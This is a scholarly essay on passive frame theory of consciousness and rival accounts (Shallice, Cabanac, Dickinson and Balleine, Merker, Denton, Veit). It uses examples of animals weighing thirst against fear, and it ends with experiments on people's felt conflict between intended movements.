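The contents of the conscious field do not alter one another. The smell of smoke doesn't make the cave feel colder or the opening look wider. This separation is useful because an animal that stopped seeing food whenever it was full would be at a disadvantage later. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues also point out that a small child who could switch off pain or fear at will would fare badly. The separation also means that the animal sees things whether or not they are useful, so it could see the opening even when it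 had no reason to leave.

The contents then appear together in the conscious field. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues compare this to a song on the radio. The musicians may have recorded their parts separately, but a mixing console combined them so that listeners hear all the instruments at once. The field also has a point of view. It represents objects by their position relative to the animal, because an animal that saw the opening on the wrong side would walk into a wall. Morsella and colleagues think the brain rebuilds the whole field several times a second. They argue that each update must be faster than the animal's quickest voluntary movements, such as a jump of the eyes, or the animal would act on outdated information.

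The field connects to the skeletal muscle system, which contains many unconscious mechanisms that can each start a particular kind of act. All of them have access to the entire field, but each responds only to certain contents. Smoke activates a plan to get away, and warmth activates a plan to stay. As in ideomotor theory, a content can activate a plan directly, and the plan will run unless an incompatible one is also active. Active plans send signals back to perceptual systems, and the animal experiences these signals as urges, so it now feels inclined both to leave and to stay.

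The contents must be in a perceptual form, such as how a thing smells or how an act would look and feel once done, but they don't have to be perceptions of the outside world. Morsella and colleagues describe this form as a common language that many action mechanisms can use. They suggest that the older mechanisms, like the one that makes people startle at a spider, originally evolved to respond to objects.

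The animal can't walk in two directions at once, so one plan must influence its legs more than the other. An unconscious mechanism chooses between them, and its choice reflects everything in the conscious field at that instant. Morsella and colleagues call this a "frame check".

In a second example, the animal has acquired language and is sitting at a Thanksgiving dinner. A famous saying comes to mind, and the animal is inclined to say it aloud. A moment later it smells hot chocolate and is inclined to drink. It can't drink and speak at once, and it ends up keeping the saying to itself.

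The theory describes what happens before the choice in much more detail than the choice itself. Morsella and colleagues suggest that stronger plans tend to prevail, but they doubt that any general rule covers all conflicts, because each depends on the systems involved. They may be right about brains, but without such a rule the theory can't be used to predict whether the animal will leave the cave.

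### Why the field is passive and still essential

The field is passive because it has no memory and doesn't reason or choose, although people usually credit consciousness with all three. When someone consciously remembers a name, an unconscious memory system has found the name and the field only presents it. Morsella and colleagues compare consciousness to the Internet, which lets two people in different cities have an argument but can't settle it for them. The field also works the same way whether or not there is conflict, which was already part of the 2005 theory.

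The conscious field is essential because its contents have no other way of influencing an act together. If an animal in a warm, smoky cave never became conscious of the smoke, it would stay. If it lost the feeling of warmth, it would leave without hesitating. Morsella and colleagues add that the brain has no backup when a content is missing. A person with a high fever may act on a delusion because they lack the knowledge they would normally use to tell what is real, and nothing else in the brain makes up for it.

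Liad Mudrik questioned whether consciousness still integrates anything in this theory. In the Internet comparison the two people do the integrating, and in the brain the unconscious mechanisms do it. She suggested it would be more accurate to say that consciousness enables unconscious integration. She seems to be right, but the correction doesn't weaken the theory much. By 2024 Heredia Cedillo and colleagues were saying that the field "permits" contents to influence action together, which is close to what she proposed. She also asked why sharing information should involve experience at all, which is much harder to answer.

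Bernhard Hommel and Reinout Wiers raised a timing problem. In laboratory conflict tasks people typically respond within about 450 milliseconds, while estimates of how long a stimulus takes to become conscious run to hundreds of milliseconds. That leaves little or no time for a frame check. The requirement that the field be rebuilt very quickly doesn't help, because a field can be renewed often and still lag behind events, just as a live television broadcast can show fifty pictures a second and run several seconds behind the match.

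This objection is serious for split-second choices. It is much weaker for smoke in a cave or a breath held under water, where the conflict lasts for seconds or minutes and the conscious contents have plenty of time to appear. The theory might therefore be right only about slow conflicts, although Morsella and colleagues present it as an account of fast ones too.

### How the field differs from a workspace

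In passive frame theory, conscious information affects only the mechanisms that control skeletal muscle. Baars's global workspace theory can sound similar, but there the information also reaches the processors that interpret it and produce further contents.

Suppose the smell of smoke reminds the animal of an earlier fire. A workspace theorist can say that the conscious smell became available to memory, which then produced the recollection. Morsella and colleagues have to say that the unconscious processing behind the smell also triggered the recollection, which then joined the smell in the conscious field as a separate content. They accept the consequence that one conscious thought does not lead directly to another.

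Andrew Vonasch, E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister disputed passive frame theory's claim that conscious thoughts do not lead to one another. They gave the example of someone working out when to leave for the airport. The person starts from the take-off time and subtracts the time needed to walk to the gate, then the time for check-in, then the time for the taxi ride. Each step uses the result of the one before, and the person ends up knowing something new. They argued that this would be impossible if the theory's claim were true.

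The theory may already have a way around this problem, because silent speech is a kind of action. The thought of the take-off time could activate a plan to say the next step silently, and the signals from that plan could produce the next thought. Morsella and colleagues describe a "conscious-unconscious cycle" that would allow for this. But if the cycle can support a whole chain of reasoning, then conscious contents affect later contents through one extra step, and the conscious field differs less from a workspace than it first appears to.

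Andreas Keller doubted that only skeletal muscle has access to the conscious field. Imagining a favourite dessert makes the mouth water, more so in people with more vivid imagery, and salivary glands are not muscles. Keller admitted that an unconscious process might cause both the image and the saliva. But he pointed out that when someone pictures a dessert and reaches for it, an unconscious process could likewise cause both the image and the reach. Anyone who explains salivation this way needs a reason not to explain reaching the same way, and if the explanation applies to both, the conscious field has no effect.

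### Could the brain just add up the responses?

Heredia Cedillo and colleagues raise the objection that the frame check in their own theory may be unnecessary. Smoke could activate the plan to leave, warmth could activate the plan to stay, and the person could follow whichever plan was more strongly activated, with no need for a conscious field. They give two replies to this objection.

Their first reply, which follows Morsella's 2005 position, is that they are describing what evolved. Adding up strengths might have worked, but the brain happened to evolve a conscious field instead. This is a legitimate answer, but if an unconscious solution is possible, the usefulness of combining inclinations is no evidence that consciousness does the combining. That evidence has to come from experiments showing that people can't combine inclinations unconsciously.

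In a second, more ambitious reply, Heredia Cedillo and colleagues argue that adding up strengths isn't enough, because the right response to one thing often depends on what else is present (psychologists call this conditional discrimination). They add that formal computation cannot solve the problem with as many stimuli as people normally face.

A small example shows why the first part of this reply is correct. Suppose an animal should act if it detects X alone or Y alone, but keep still if it detects both or neither. X and Y each contribute a strength of 1, and the animal acts whenever the total is above 0.5.

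| What is present | Correct response | Total from adding | Total with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Keep still | 0 | 0 |
| X alone | Act | 1 | 1 |
| Y alone | Act | 1 | 1 |
| Both | Keep still | 2 (acts by mistake) | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Adding fails in the last row, whatever the numbers. If the two strengths are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*, then *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*, because the animal has to act on X alone and on Y alone. *t* can't be below zero, because the animal has to keep still when nothing is there. So *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, and the animal will always act when both are present.

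One extra unit fixes this. It becomes active only when X and Y are both present, and then contributes −2. This unit can also work by addition, with a threshold of 1.5. The last row then sums to zero, so the animal stays still. None of this has to be conscious. A hallway light with a switch at each end follows the same rule using ordinary wiring, since it is on when exactly one switch is up.

So the example supports Heredia Cedillo and colleagues' argument against simple addition, but it does not support a conscious field. The same is true of their soccer example. Whether a defender should pass back to the goalkeeper can depend on the distance between a midfielder and an opponent. Separate responses to each player, however strong, don't include that distance. But the process that measures it could be unconscious, like much of the rest of vision.

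### What the intractability results prove

The problem gets harder as the number of stimuli grows. Each stimulus can be present or absent, so 30 of them can occur in more than a billion combinations. No brain could have a separate unit for every combination, which is roughly what Heredia Cedillo and colleagues mean when they say the problem is beyond formal computation.

They cite a 1995 paper and a 2011 book by the computer scientist John Tsotsos, who is known for a result about visual search. If a system has a description of its target, search time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the image. Without a description, the general problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the image grows. The 1995 paper extends this kind of argument to robots that link stimuli directly to behaviour without internal representations.

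Results like these concern exact solutions to a general problem for every possible input. They don't rule out methods that work well on the inputs that do arise, or that use a goal to narrow the search. Tsotsos treated them as a reason to study the shortcuts that make vision feasible. His 2011 book, *A Computational Perspective on Visual Attention*, is therefore weak support for the view that computation can't do the job.

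The results also apply to brains. A brain has limited neurons and time, so a problem too large for any computer is also too large for a brain whose workings a computer could imitate. To escape this limit, the conscious field would have to do something that no computation can reproduce. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues seem to accept this, but they say only that the field manages it "in ways that have yet to be identified". A simpler possibility is that people don't solve the general problem either. They overlook things in plain sight, and defenders often pass to the wrong player.

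To make the idea more plausible, Heredia Cedillo and colleagues compare the field to a loudspeaker, which reproduces a guitar, a bass and a flute at the same time without computing anything. They say that a program to do this would be extremely complicated, but it would be simple, because the combined sound wave is the sum of the separate waves and audio software mixes tracks by adding numbers. The comparison therefore illustrates addition, which they had just rejected as inadequate.

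Machines have also made the claim outdated. The language models in wide use by late 2026 interpret each word of a text in light of the other words, largely by comparing words in pairs. A thousand words form 499,500 pairs, far fewer than the number of possible combinations of a thousand words. Repeating the process in many layers lets the models respond to relations among larger groups. Driverless taxis, which by then had carried passengers in several American cities for years, face a situation closer to the soccer problem. Whether a taxi should brake for a cyclist can depend on the gap between the cyclist and a parked truck.

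These systems make mistakes, as people do, but they use formal computation to respond to one thing in light of many others, so the claim that formal systems can't do this is false. Only the first reply remains, that human beings may depend on a conscious field to combine their inclinations even though a machine can manage without one.

The theory may already include a comparison of strengths. In 2016 Morsella and colleagues named the relative strengths of the competing systems as one factor that decides a conflict. The field might provide the context that determines how strong each plan is, and an unconscious comparison might then decide between the plans. This proposal would be more modest and more believable than the one from 2024.

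### Do conscious contents really leave one another alone?

Demis Basso accepted the general structure of the theory but thought it exaggerated encapsulation. Morsella and colleagues had compared consciousness to an interpreter who translates for two people in a dispute. Basso pointed out that real interpreters affect the discussion through their choice of words and tone, even when they don't mean to.

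Basso also offered a figure that looks at first like five line segments. If viewers turn their heads 90 degrees to the left, the letters E and F appear, and he claimed that they can never again see only the segments because knowledge has changed what they see. He cited research in which people could deliberately influence which way a silhouette appeared to spin. Finally, he noted that people planning a short route through several places revise it as they go and report being aware of doing so, which is difficult to explain if they are conscious only of finished results.

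Morsella and colleagues had already allowed for some of this in their article. They accept that the unconscious inputs behind one conscious content can affect how the brain produces another. On that view, the letters appear because stored knowledge now contributes to the unconscious processing of the figure, not because a conscious thought about letters has acted on a conscious image of lines. They also accept that people can change their experience indirectly, for example by imagining something frightening. They set such cases aside because the creature in the cave can't do this.

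This defence is consistent, but it makes encapsulation very difficult to test. When someone has a thought and then another experience changes, a critic can say that the thought changed the experience, while a defender can say that the processing behind the thought did, and both would expect the same reports. The spinning silhouette is the hardest case for the defender, because the person's own will seems to make the difference. A defender would have to explain this effect as indirect, perhaps through where the person looks.

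The theory can hold even if encapsulation is incomplete. It requires that pain persist when people want it to stop and that hunger persist when they are dieting, and everyday experience confirms both. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues now say that "most" contents are encapsulated, which fits the evidence better than the unqualified principle of 2016. This qualification also weakens the case that one conscious thought never leads directly to another, which rested on the stricter version.

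### Attention and the little person in the head

Dux (2016), in *Getting back from the basics*, objected that the theory ignores attention. Attention takes effort and depends on a person's goals, so if people can't become conscious of anything without it, he argued, consciousness can't be entirely passive. Elizabeth Franz was also surprised that Morsella and colleagues had not discussed how attention relates to consciousness.

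Dux relied partly on attentional blink experiments, in which people watch a rapid series of images and try to report two targets. They often miss the second target if it appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first, apparently because the first is still occupying their attention. In one such study, brain scans showed that scenes people missed still activated a visual area that responds to places but did not activate the lateral prefrontal cortex. In a study of binocular rivalry that Dux also cited, recordings of brain activity indicated that the two competing pictures stopped alternating when people turned their attention elsewhere.

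This is good evidence that attention affects what people see, but weaker evidence that consciousness is active. Attention could help determine which contents the brain produces while the field only presents them, and Morsella and colleagues had already allowed that the brain's control systems can influence the generators. Dux's findings are a stronger objection to their view that contents "just happen", because what a person sees evidently depends in part on what they are trying to do.

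In the 2025 commentary, Morsella and colleagues treat attention as an effect of processes such as the activation of priority signals and task sets. A task set is the brain's preparation for a particular job. When someone is looking for their keys, this preparation might strengthen the processing of small metallic objects, so that the keys stand out. "Attention" would then be a name for that outcome, not for a separate power that directs the search.

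The alternative invites the idea of a homunculus, a person inside the head who directs attention. That person would also need a way of deciding what to attend to, so the same question arises again. Passive frame theory may seem open to this criticism itself, since it describes a display, which suggests a viewer. In 2016 Morsella and colleagues conceded that the theory resembles what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, an imaginary place in the brain where experience is shown to an audience. They answered that the audience consists of many simple motor mechanisms, none of which can do what the whole system does. This avoids the regress, because a mechanism that only starts a cough doesn't need an inner viewer of its own.

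Even if attention is described as an effect, Dux's evidence still shows that rivalry stops when something that depends on a person's goals is directed elsewhere. But this description removes the reason for thinking that consciousness itself is responsible for this.

The evidence Dux cited comes from vision, and smell may be different. Merker noted that people who have stopped noticing the hum of a refrigerator can hear it again by attending to it. They can't recover the smell of their own home in the same way, and usually notice it only after a long absence. Attention still affects smell, since it makes faint odours easier to detect. But attention may naturally have a smaller role in a theory developed around smell than in one developed around vision.

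### Does the theory explain anything, or only report a correlation?

Wolfgang Prinz argued that a good explanation of what something is for must describe the thing independently of its supposed function and show why it is suited to that function. The explanation that legs are for walking does both, because mechanics describes a leg and a step in the same terms. Explaining consciousness by action control does not, because consciousness is a matter of experience, while action control is a matter of behaviour and brain activity. Prinz thought that "consciousness" in passive frame theory had come to mean little more than whatever action selection requires. Even if consciousness and action selection always occur together, he wrote, that does not explain how they are related.

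Morsella and colleagues responded that definitions belong at the end of an inquiry and that researchers can begin with clear contrasts, such as the one between nausea and the pupil reflex. This is a fair answer to the first condition, because people can recognise nausea without any theory of action.

They conceded most of the second condition, writing that the theory does not address how neurons produce conscious states. They claimed instead that it accounts for a range of facts, such as why people are conscious of things unrelated to what they are doing. The theory does explain why an animal with several encapsulated systems and one set of muscles would benefit from a common display. But the explanation does not require the display to be felt. The same description would fit a control panel, so the theory does not answer Mudrik's question about experience.

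Morsella and colleagues' claim that the conscious field "wholly and exclusively" determines voluntary behaviour risks a different kind of circularity, which is easier to avoid. If "voluntary" just means "consciously controlled", the claim is true by definition. "Integrated action" is a better term, because observers can tell from behaviour alone whether an act reflects one inclination or several. Researchers can then hide one of the relevant stimuli from a person's awareness and see whether it still affects what the person does.

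## Other theories in which consciousness settles competition over action

A thirsty antelope takes a few steps towards a water hole with a lion lying beside it, then stops and backs away. Morsella gave a similar example in 2005, in which a leopard guards food, and observed that such a conflict shows in behaviour only over time. At any one moment the antelope is either approaching or retreating, so an onlooker has to infer that it is inclined to do both.

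According to supramodular interaction theory, the antelope's water-intake system inclines it to drink, its tissue-damage system inclines it to keep away, and these inclinations can both influence a single act only because the antelope feels both. Morsella limited the 2005 theory to human beings, so extending it to an antelope assumes that antelopes are conscious. Several other theorists would agree that the antelope feels thirst and fear, but they think those feelings have a different function.

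### Selecting one plan

In *The dual functions of consciousness* (1972), the British neuropsychologist Tim Shallice divided the mind into action systems, each resembling a plan. Only one can be fully active at a time, though others may be weakly active. For the antelope, the plan to drink competes with the plan to run. A signal that Shallice called the selector input makes one plan dominant and sets its goal, such as the near edge of the pool. He suggested that this signal has the properties of consciousness.

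In Shallice's model, then, consciousness does the choosing, which passive frame theory denies. The two theories also differ on which conflicts should matter. An antelope deciding whether to approach the pool from the left or the right has two competing plans, and Shallice's model treats them like any other pair. Morsella would say that both plans belong to the instrumental system, which can choose between them unconsciously.

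Norman and Shallice (1980), in *Attention to Action*, later gave deliberate control a smaller role. They proposed that a routine mechanism, contention scheduling, selects among competing action routines. A supervisory system biases this process when an act is new, poorly learned or dangerous, or when it requires planning. On this account, the antelope could drink at a familiar pool without deliberate control, and the lion's arrival would engage the supervisory system.

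This makes practice important in a way it isn't for Morsella. A competitive swimmer puts off each breath until the next turn of the head, hundreds of times in a session, often while thinking about something else. Norman and Shallice can say that the conflict has become routine, but Morsella has to say that the urge to breathe is still in the swimmer's conscious field and influencing the stroke, even if the swimmer hardly notices it. Norman and Shallice were explaining deliberate control, and a person can feel an urge without deliberately controlling anything, so the example doesn't refute Morsella. It would still be worth finding out whether highly practised swimmers can lose the feeling altogether and keep the timing.

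### One scale for every need

Shallice's model leaves open how an animal compares needs that have nothing in common, such as getting water and avoiding injury. The physiologist Michel Cabanac (1992), in *Pleasure the common currency*, proposed that animals compare them by how pleasant or unpleasant they feel. On his account, an animal adds up the pleasure and displeasure it can expect from each course of action and takes the one with the best total.

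An animal with nine kinds of need would require 36 rules to settle each pair separately, but only nine conversions to put them all on a common scale. The scale also provides a general rule for which inclination wins, a rule that passive frame theory lacks.

Cabanac (1986) had already tried to measure such an exchange in *Money versus pain*. He paid ten healthy men to sit against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. In five of the six sessions, he paid them according to how long they lasted, at rates from 0.2 to about 7.8 French francs per 20 seconds, each rate 2.5 times the one below it. The men began to report pain after about 15 seconds, and their pain ratings then rose linearly with time. The time they held out rose linearly with the logarithm of the pay.

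A simple model shows what this implies. Suppose that pain starts at time *t*₀ and grows by *k* units a second, and that a man stops when it outweighs what the current rate of pay, *m*, is worth to him, *V*(*m*). He will stop at

*T* = *t*₀ + *V*(*m*)/*k*.

If *T* rises with the logarithm of *m*, then so does *V*(*m*), provided that the pay doesn't change how fast the pain grows. Raising the pay from 0.2 to 0.5 francs would therefore add as much endurance as raising it from about 3.1 to 7.8. The men traded money against pain in an orderly way, and Cabanac concluded that money loses some of its usefulness when it competes with pain.

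It is harder to show that pleasure was the currency. Any process that consistently weighs pay against pain would produce a similar curve, whether or not the men felt the result. Animals can't rate their pleasure, so Cabanac measured it by what they choose. But if an antelope's pleasure is defined by its choices, the claim that antelopes choose what is most pleasant can't be wrong. The claim becomes testable only if researchers measure pleasure in one situation and use it to predict choices in another.

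Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, notes that theorists disagree widely about what determines how an animal's options are ranked. Pleasure is one candidate, and biological fitness, which involves no feeling, is another.

Neuroscientists distinguish "liking", the pleasure of having a reward, from "wanting", the pull towards it, because each can change without the other. In their October 2026 review, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige warn that a single scale from bad to good may combine components that relate to consciousness differently. Anselme and Robinson (2016) argue that wanting and liking both depend on unconscious mechanisms, which they think is why people struggle to control them. If so, an animal's brain might compare its needs first and produce the feeling afterwards.

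Morsella had a different reason to doubt a common currency. Hunger, thirst and fear each respond to their own stimuli and hormones and involve partly separate learning, so there is no general "drive" that merely varies in amount. This is a good argument against a single source of motivation, but motivations from different sources could still be compared on a single scale, just as goods from different factories can be compared by price.

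### Learning what a need is worth

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine gave feeling a role before the choice. In their theory, bodily needs and goal-directed action belong to separate systems, and an animal's needs can't directly determine what it works for. The animal has to learn what to work for by experiencing the outcome while it has the need, a process they called incentive learning.

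Their evidence came from experiments on rats. In one, described in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*, hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One act earned food pellets and the other sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. A thirsty rat should prefer the liquid, but the rats performed the act that had earned it more often only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Similarly, rats that had learned to press a lever for food when hungry didn't press less when full until they had eaten the food in that state.

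Balleine and Dickinson found a similar effect with illness in 1991. Rats that had worked for a sugar solution and then became sick after drinking it kept working for it until they tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Dickinson and Balleine later proposed that conscious pleasure and disgust serve to inform the part of the brain that plans actions about an outcome's value to the body.

The antelope at the water hole has often drunk when thirsty, so it already knows the value of water. Dickinson and Balleine's theory is better illustrated by an antelope that has eaten juicy wild melons when hungry but never when thirsty. They would expect growing thirst not to send it looking for melons until it had eaten one while thirsty. They would also allow an experienced antelope to weigh thirst against danger using values it had already learned. Morsella's theory requires the antelope to feel thirst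 and fear together at the time of the conflict. In principle, a drug that removed the feeling of thirst but left memory and planning intact would distinguish the two theories, because under Dickinson and Balleine's theory the antelope might still approach the water using what it had learned.

One finding that limits the theory comes from Kent Berridge's laboratory, which, along with Terry Robinson's, has supplied much of the evidence on wanting. In a 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Berridge, rats learned that a lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and they kept away from it. The researchers then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it before they had tasted salt again. The need had changed the pull of the signal without any new experience of the outcome.

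Researchers usually reconcile the results by saying that signals and learned actions follow different rules. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the apparent contradiction, cautions that a distinction important to the experimenter may not matter to the rat. *Animal emotion* makes the compatible point that animals have evolved several ways to revalue a reward, and incentive learning is only one of them.

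The other limit is that Dickinson and Balleine's idea works best if discovering that a drink is good for the body makes it taste better. According to *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, pleasure changes much less than wanting does. If so, taste would only partly reflect how good the drink is for the body.

A November 2025 article, *The value of consciousness*, argues that Dickinson and Balleine gave consciousness too small a role. Their theory requires consciousness for learning what a reward is worth, but not for learning that an act produces it. The article cites experiments by Skora and colleagues in which people needed awareness even to learn simple links between acts and rewards. It conjectures that animals have to feel rewards to make full use of them in guiding complex behaviour over time. This view is closer to that of Morsella, who also predicted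 that nobody can unconsciously perform an instrumental act for an incentive, though his reason was that such an act combines two response systems.

### Finding the way in a moving world

Björn Merker's *The Liabilities of Mobility* (2005) starts from the problems that movement creates for animals. For example, when an antelope turns its head, the image of a lion sweeps across its eyes, just as it would if the lion had run. Merker argued that a brain that can tell these cases apart can present the animal with a stable world to act in, and that consciousness evolved as this presentation.

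Merker's 2007 article, *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, added the competition over action. An animal has to settle on a target, an action and a motive, and each depends on the others. Thirst makes the pool a target, but the lion's position makes one side of the pool better than the other. If the lion gets up, running becomes the best action, and the nearest gap in the bushes becomes the target. Merker proposed that the brain settles all three together, in a model of the body and its surroundings with the animal at the centre. As Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige summarise his proposal, the core of the conscious state is a set of systems in the upper brainstem and just above it, and the cortex supplies much of the content.

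Merker's theory is the closest of these to passive frame theory, which borrowed from it. Both describe a display with a point of view that other mechanisms use to guide behaviour, but they differ over what the display has to combine. For Merker, an animal needs the display even to explore with no predator nearby, because it still has to match a target to a movement. In Morsella's theory, the instrumental system could guide a purely exploratory walk unconsciously, because only one response system is involved.

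Breath-holding, by contrast, is a central case for Morsella but a marginal one for Merker, whose theory was designed for animals moving toward something. A swimmer keeping still under ice has two strong motives but no target to move toward.

### Needs that take over

The physiologist Derek Denton and colleagues thought that the first conscious states were feelings about the inside of the body. In *The role of primordial emotions in the evolutionary origin of consciousness* (2009), they grouped thirst, air hunger, pain and the craving for salt as primordial emotions. Each consists of a sensation and a compelling intention to do what will end it. A severe one can occupy the whole of consciousness.

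Denton thinks an animal's needs compete for control and the most urgent one can win outright. Feeling makes that need impossible to ignore. If the antelope becomes thirsty enough, its fear of the lion should fade from its attention and it should go to the water. Morsella would expect the fear to remain and keep influencing how the antelope drinks, however strong the thirst becomes.

The theories also disagree about the simplest animal that could benefit from consciousness. In the theory of primordial emotions, an animal with one overwhelming need could have an emotion that would help keep it alive. In Morsella's theory, feelings also occur without conflict, but they would be useless to a species with only one response system because it would have nothing to combine.

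Denton observed that thirsty mammals stop feeling thirsty within minutes of drinking, well before the water has restored their blood to normal. This lets an animal drink quickly and leave, which is valuable when predators wait at the water hole. It suggests that the feeling of thirst serves to control drinking and doesn't simply reflect how dry the body is. Cabanac could draw the same conclusion, since the pleasure of water falls as the animal drinks, and so could Morsella. The observation therefore supports this family of theories more than any one of them.

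### Trade-offs over a lifetime

In *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*, the philosopher of biology Walter Veit (2023) proposed that consciousness evolved to deal with trade-offs between actions. He argued that feeling good or bad lets an animal evaluate its options in light of its condition and prospects. For example, an antelope with a fawn to feed needs more water than one without, but if she dies, she loses this fawn and every later one. A starving antelope near the end of her life has less to lose. Veit called the difficulty of making such trade-offs "pathological complexity", and argued that it increased sharply when animals with mobile, flexible bodies appeared in the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago.

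Veit, like Cabanac, proposes a common currency. Cabanac's currency compares needs that conflict now, while Veit's also covers choices between present and future, such as whether to breed this year or wait. Veit therefore expects consciousness to vary in degree and kind across species, as other biological traits do, depending on the trade-offs each species faces. For Morsella, the important variable is how many encapsulated systems share the skeletal muscles.

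Life-history trade-offs can't be enough for consciousness, because a tree also has to divide its resources between growth and seeds. Even in mammals, hormones settle much of the balance between growth, immunity and reproduction without the animal feeling it. Veit can answer that evaluation is needed for behaviour, where the options change from minute to minute. This is reasonable, but it adds a mobile body as a condition, which brings his view closer to Merker's and Morsella's.

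Cabanac faces a difficulty here too. Brown and Birch, in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of pain*, discuss the objection that a nematode worm makes simple trade-offs with a mechanism that is probably too simple for experience. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige point out that known brain circuits can settle competition over one body without conscious access. A theorist who claims that feelings settle trade-offs therefore has to say which trade-offs need them. Morsella at least has a definite answer, while the others mostly appeal to complexity, novelty or urgency, which come in degrees.

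### Why a worthwhile pain still hurts

If the antelope goes to the water and drinks, it is still afraid. Morsella attributes this to encapsulation, meaning that the thirst can't affect the fear.

A common currency is consistent with fear lingering after thirst has won the comparison, because outweighing a displeasure doesn't remove it. Cabanac's volunteers could stop at the point where the money no longer made up for the pain only if something kept track of the pain throughout. He also treated pleasure and displeasure as properties of particular sensations, so one sensation can be unpleasant while another is pleasant. The lingering fear does count against a cruder theory in which an animal feels only the balance, since the drinking antelope would then feel mild pleasure and no fear.

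The other theories can also explain why pain stays conscious during a worthwhile act. For Dickinson and Balleine, the pain still teaches the animal about the act's drawbacks. For Merker, the animal has to keep ranking its motives because its situation keeps changing. Denton's primordial emotions last until something satisfies them or a stronger one displaces them, and for Veit, injuries matter over a whole life, even when each one was worth it at the time. Shallice's 1972 model has the most trouble. Once the plan to carry on is dominant, the plan to withdraw should be in the background, yet the pain may be the most vivid thing in the person's experience. Shallice would probably have to count the pain as part of the input to the next selection.

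People who accept an electric shock for a small payment can also rate it as less painful than an identical shock that earns them nothing. This is further evidence against complete encapsulation, but it doesn't show whether the brain needs to reduce thirst and fear to one value before it acts.

Suppose that drinking at the guarded pool is worth 6 to the antelope and the danger subtracts 4, for a total of 2. A safe, muddy puddle elsewhere is also worth 2. If the brain passes on only the total, the antelope should drink the same way at both. But an animal beside a lion is likely to take short drinks, look up often and keep its legs ready to run. The total can't explain this difference, because it is 2 in both places, so the fear must reach the muscles in some other form.

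Cabanac could reply that drinking warily is a separate option, which the antelope picks because it has the highest value. That works, but the brain still has to use the separate facts about water and danger to construct that option. A combination of the two views seems more likely to be right than either alone, with a shared scale helping to decide which act the animal performs and the separate inclinations shaping how it performs it.

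Edmund Rolls has defended a position of this kind. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he holds that needs work by changing how rewarding and pleasant particular goals are, so that thirst makes water more attractive. In a 2011 article with Fabian Grabenhorst, he argued that the brain puts different rewards on a common scale without converting them into a common currency. The antelope can therefore compare water with safety and still know that it wants water. This is compatible with Morsella's view that inclinations are separate, but it doesn't show that they have to interact in consciousness.

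*Scaling up from sentience* (2025) suggests that conscious contents may not need to be combined in real time. Each could come from its own small module, and natural selection could adjust how strongly each one contributes over many generations. Antelopes would feel thirst and fear in roughly the right proportions because those that felt them in the wrong proportions died young. The article agrees with Morsella that conscious contents are separate but rejects his explanation of why we have them. It leaves most integration to unconscious processes and assumes that consciousness mainly serves memory.

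Experiments have contributed little to this dispute. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige examined a selected sample of experiments relevant to current theories of consciousness and found that none used contents that felt good or bad under their main criteria. Under their loosest criteria, 6 of 57 entries did, and these came from 4 of the 30 publications. They propose an experiment that varies conflict and pleasantness independently, and say that researchers could run it now, although it can't decide between theories that make no predictions about those variables.

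Cabanac and Morsella seem to make different predictions. An experimenter could ask thirsty volunteers to rate many drinks and many mild shocks, then offer them two kinds of choice, one between two drinks and the other between a drink that comes with a shock and no drink. The options' total ratings would be equally close in both. If a single scale settles both choices, as Cabanac proposes, they should be about equally hard. Morsella's theory implies that the choice involving the shock should feel more like a struggle, and that the struggle should continue after the person has chosen.

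## Experiments on what people feel during conflict

Comparing how much two choices feel like a struggle requires people who can rate that feeling. Morsella and his colleagues have published such ratings since 2009, mostly for conflicts much milder than one between thirst and fear. For example, a person who intends to move a finger left and right at the same time is in no danger, and an experimenter can set up the conflict as often as necessary.

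### Intending to move both ways

In *The Essence of Conscious Conflict* (2009), Morsella, Gray, Krieger and Bargh asked people to keep still while holding intentions in mind. Some intentions were compatible, while others clashed because the person intended to move both right and left. People reported stronger feelings when their intentions clashed, and this was equally true of arm and finger movements. A later brain-scanning study with 14 participants found the same difference.

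In most conflict tasks, people respond more slowly and make more mistakes when there is a conflict, so what they feel might only be annoyance at doing badly. Keeping people still rules this out, because they make no response that could be slow or wrong. Other explanations remain possible. Someone who gets ready to move both ways may tense opposing muscles and feel the tension. The request is also strange, and some people may have been reporting that strangeness.

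The experimenters also created a conflict in a system that uses smooth muscle and found no such effect. The theory depends heavily on this comparison because PRISM has to predict where feeling won't occur as well as where it will.

A missing effect is harder to interpret than an observed one. Most people can intend to move a finger, but they can't intend to tighten a smooth muscle in the same direct way. If they can't form either of two opposing intentions, they have no clash to feel, and the missing effect might have nothing to do with the type of muscle. It might show only that people feel conflicts between things they can deliberately do, which many of Morsella's critics would accept.

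An experimenter could ask D.W., the student in Ulm who can narrow and widen his pupils on command, to intend both at once and rate how that feels compared with a left-and-right finger conflict. If the two felt alike, deliberate control would seem to matter more than the type of muscle. If he felt a clash only in the finger task, that would support PRISM in someone who can form both pupil intentions. The experiment would test only one person, but it would take just an afternoon.

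### A conflict inside one system

The finger experiment also fits poorly with the theory as Morsella stated it in 2005. He argued then that people feel conflicts between response systems, such as pain against hunger, but not conflicts within one. The instrumental system handles both moving a finger left and moving it right, and neither movement serves a bodily need. On the 2005 account, that system should have been able to resolve the conflict unconsciously.

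By 2009 the emphasis had changed, and in *The Essence of Conscious Conflict* Morsella and his co-authors attributed the feeling of conflict to incompatible intentions involving skeletal muscle. They applied this to both "hot" conflicts of self-control and "cooler" laboratory conflicts. Heredia Cedillo and colleagues later held, more generally, that any conflict at the stage of action selection must affect the conscious field. Their examples of action selection include pressing one button instead of another.

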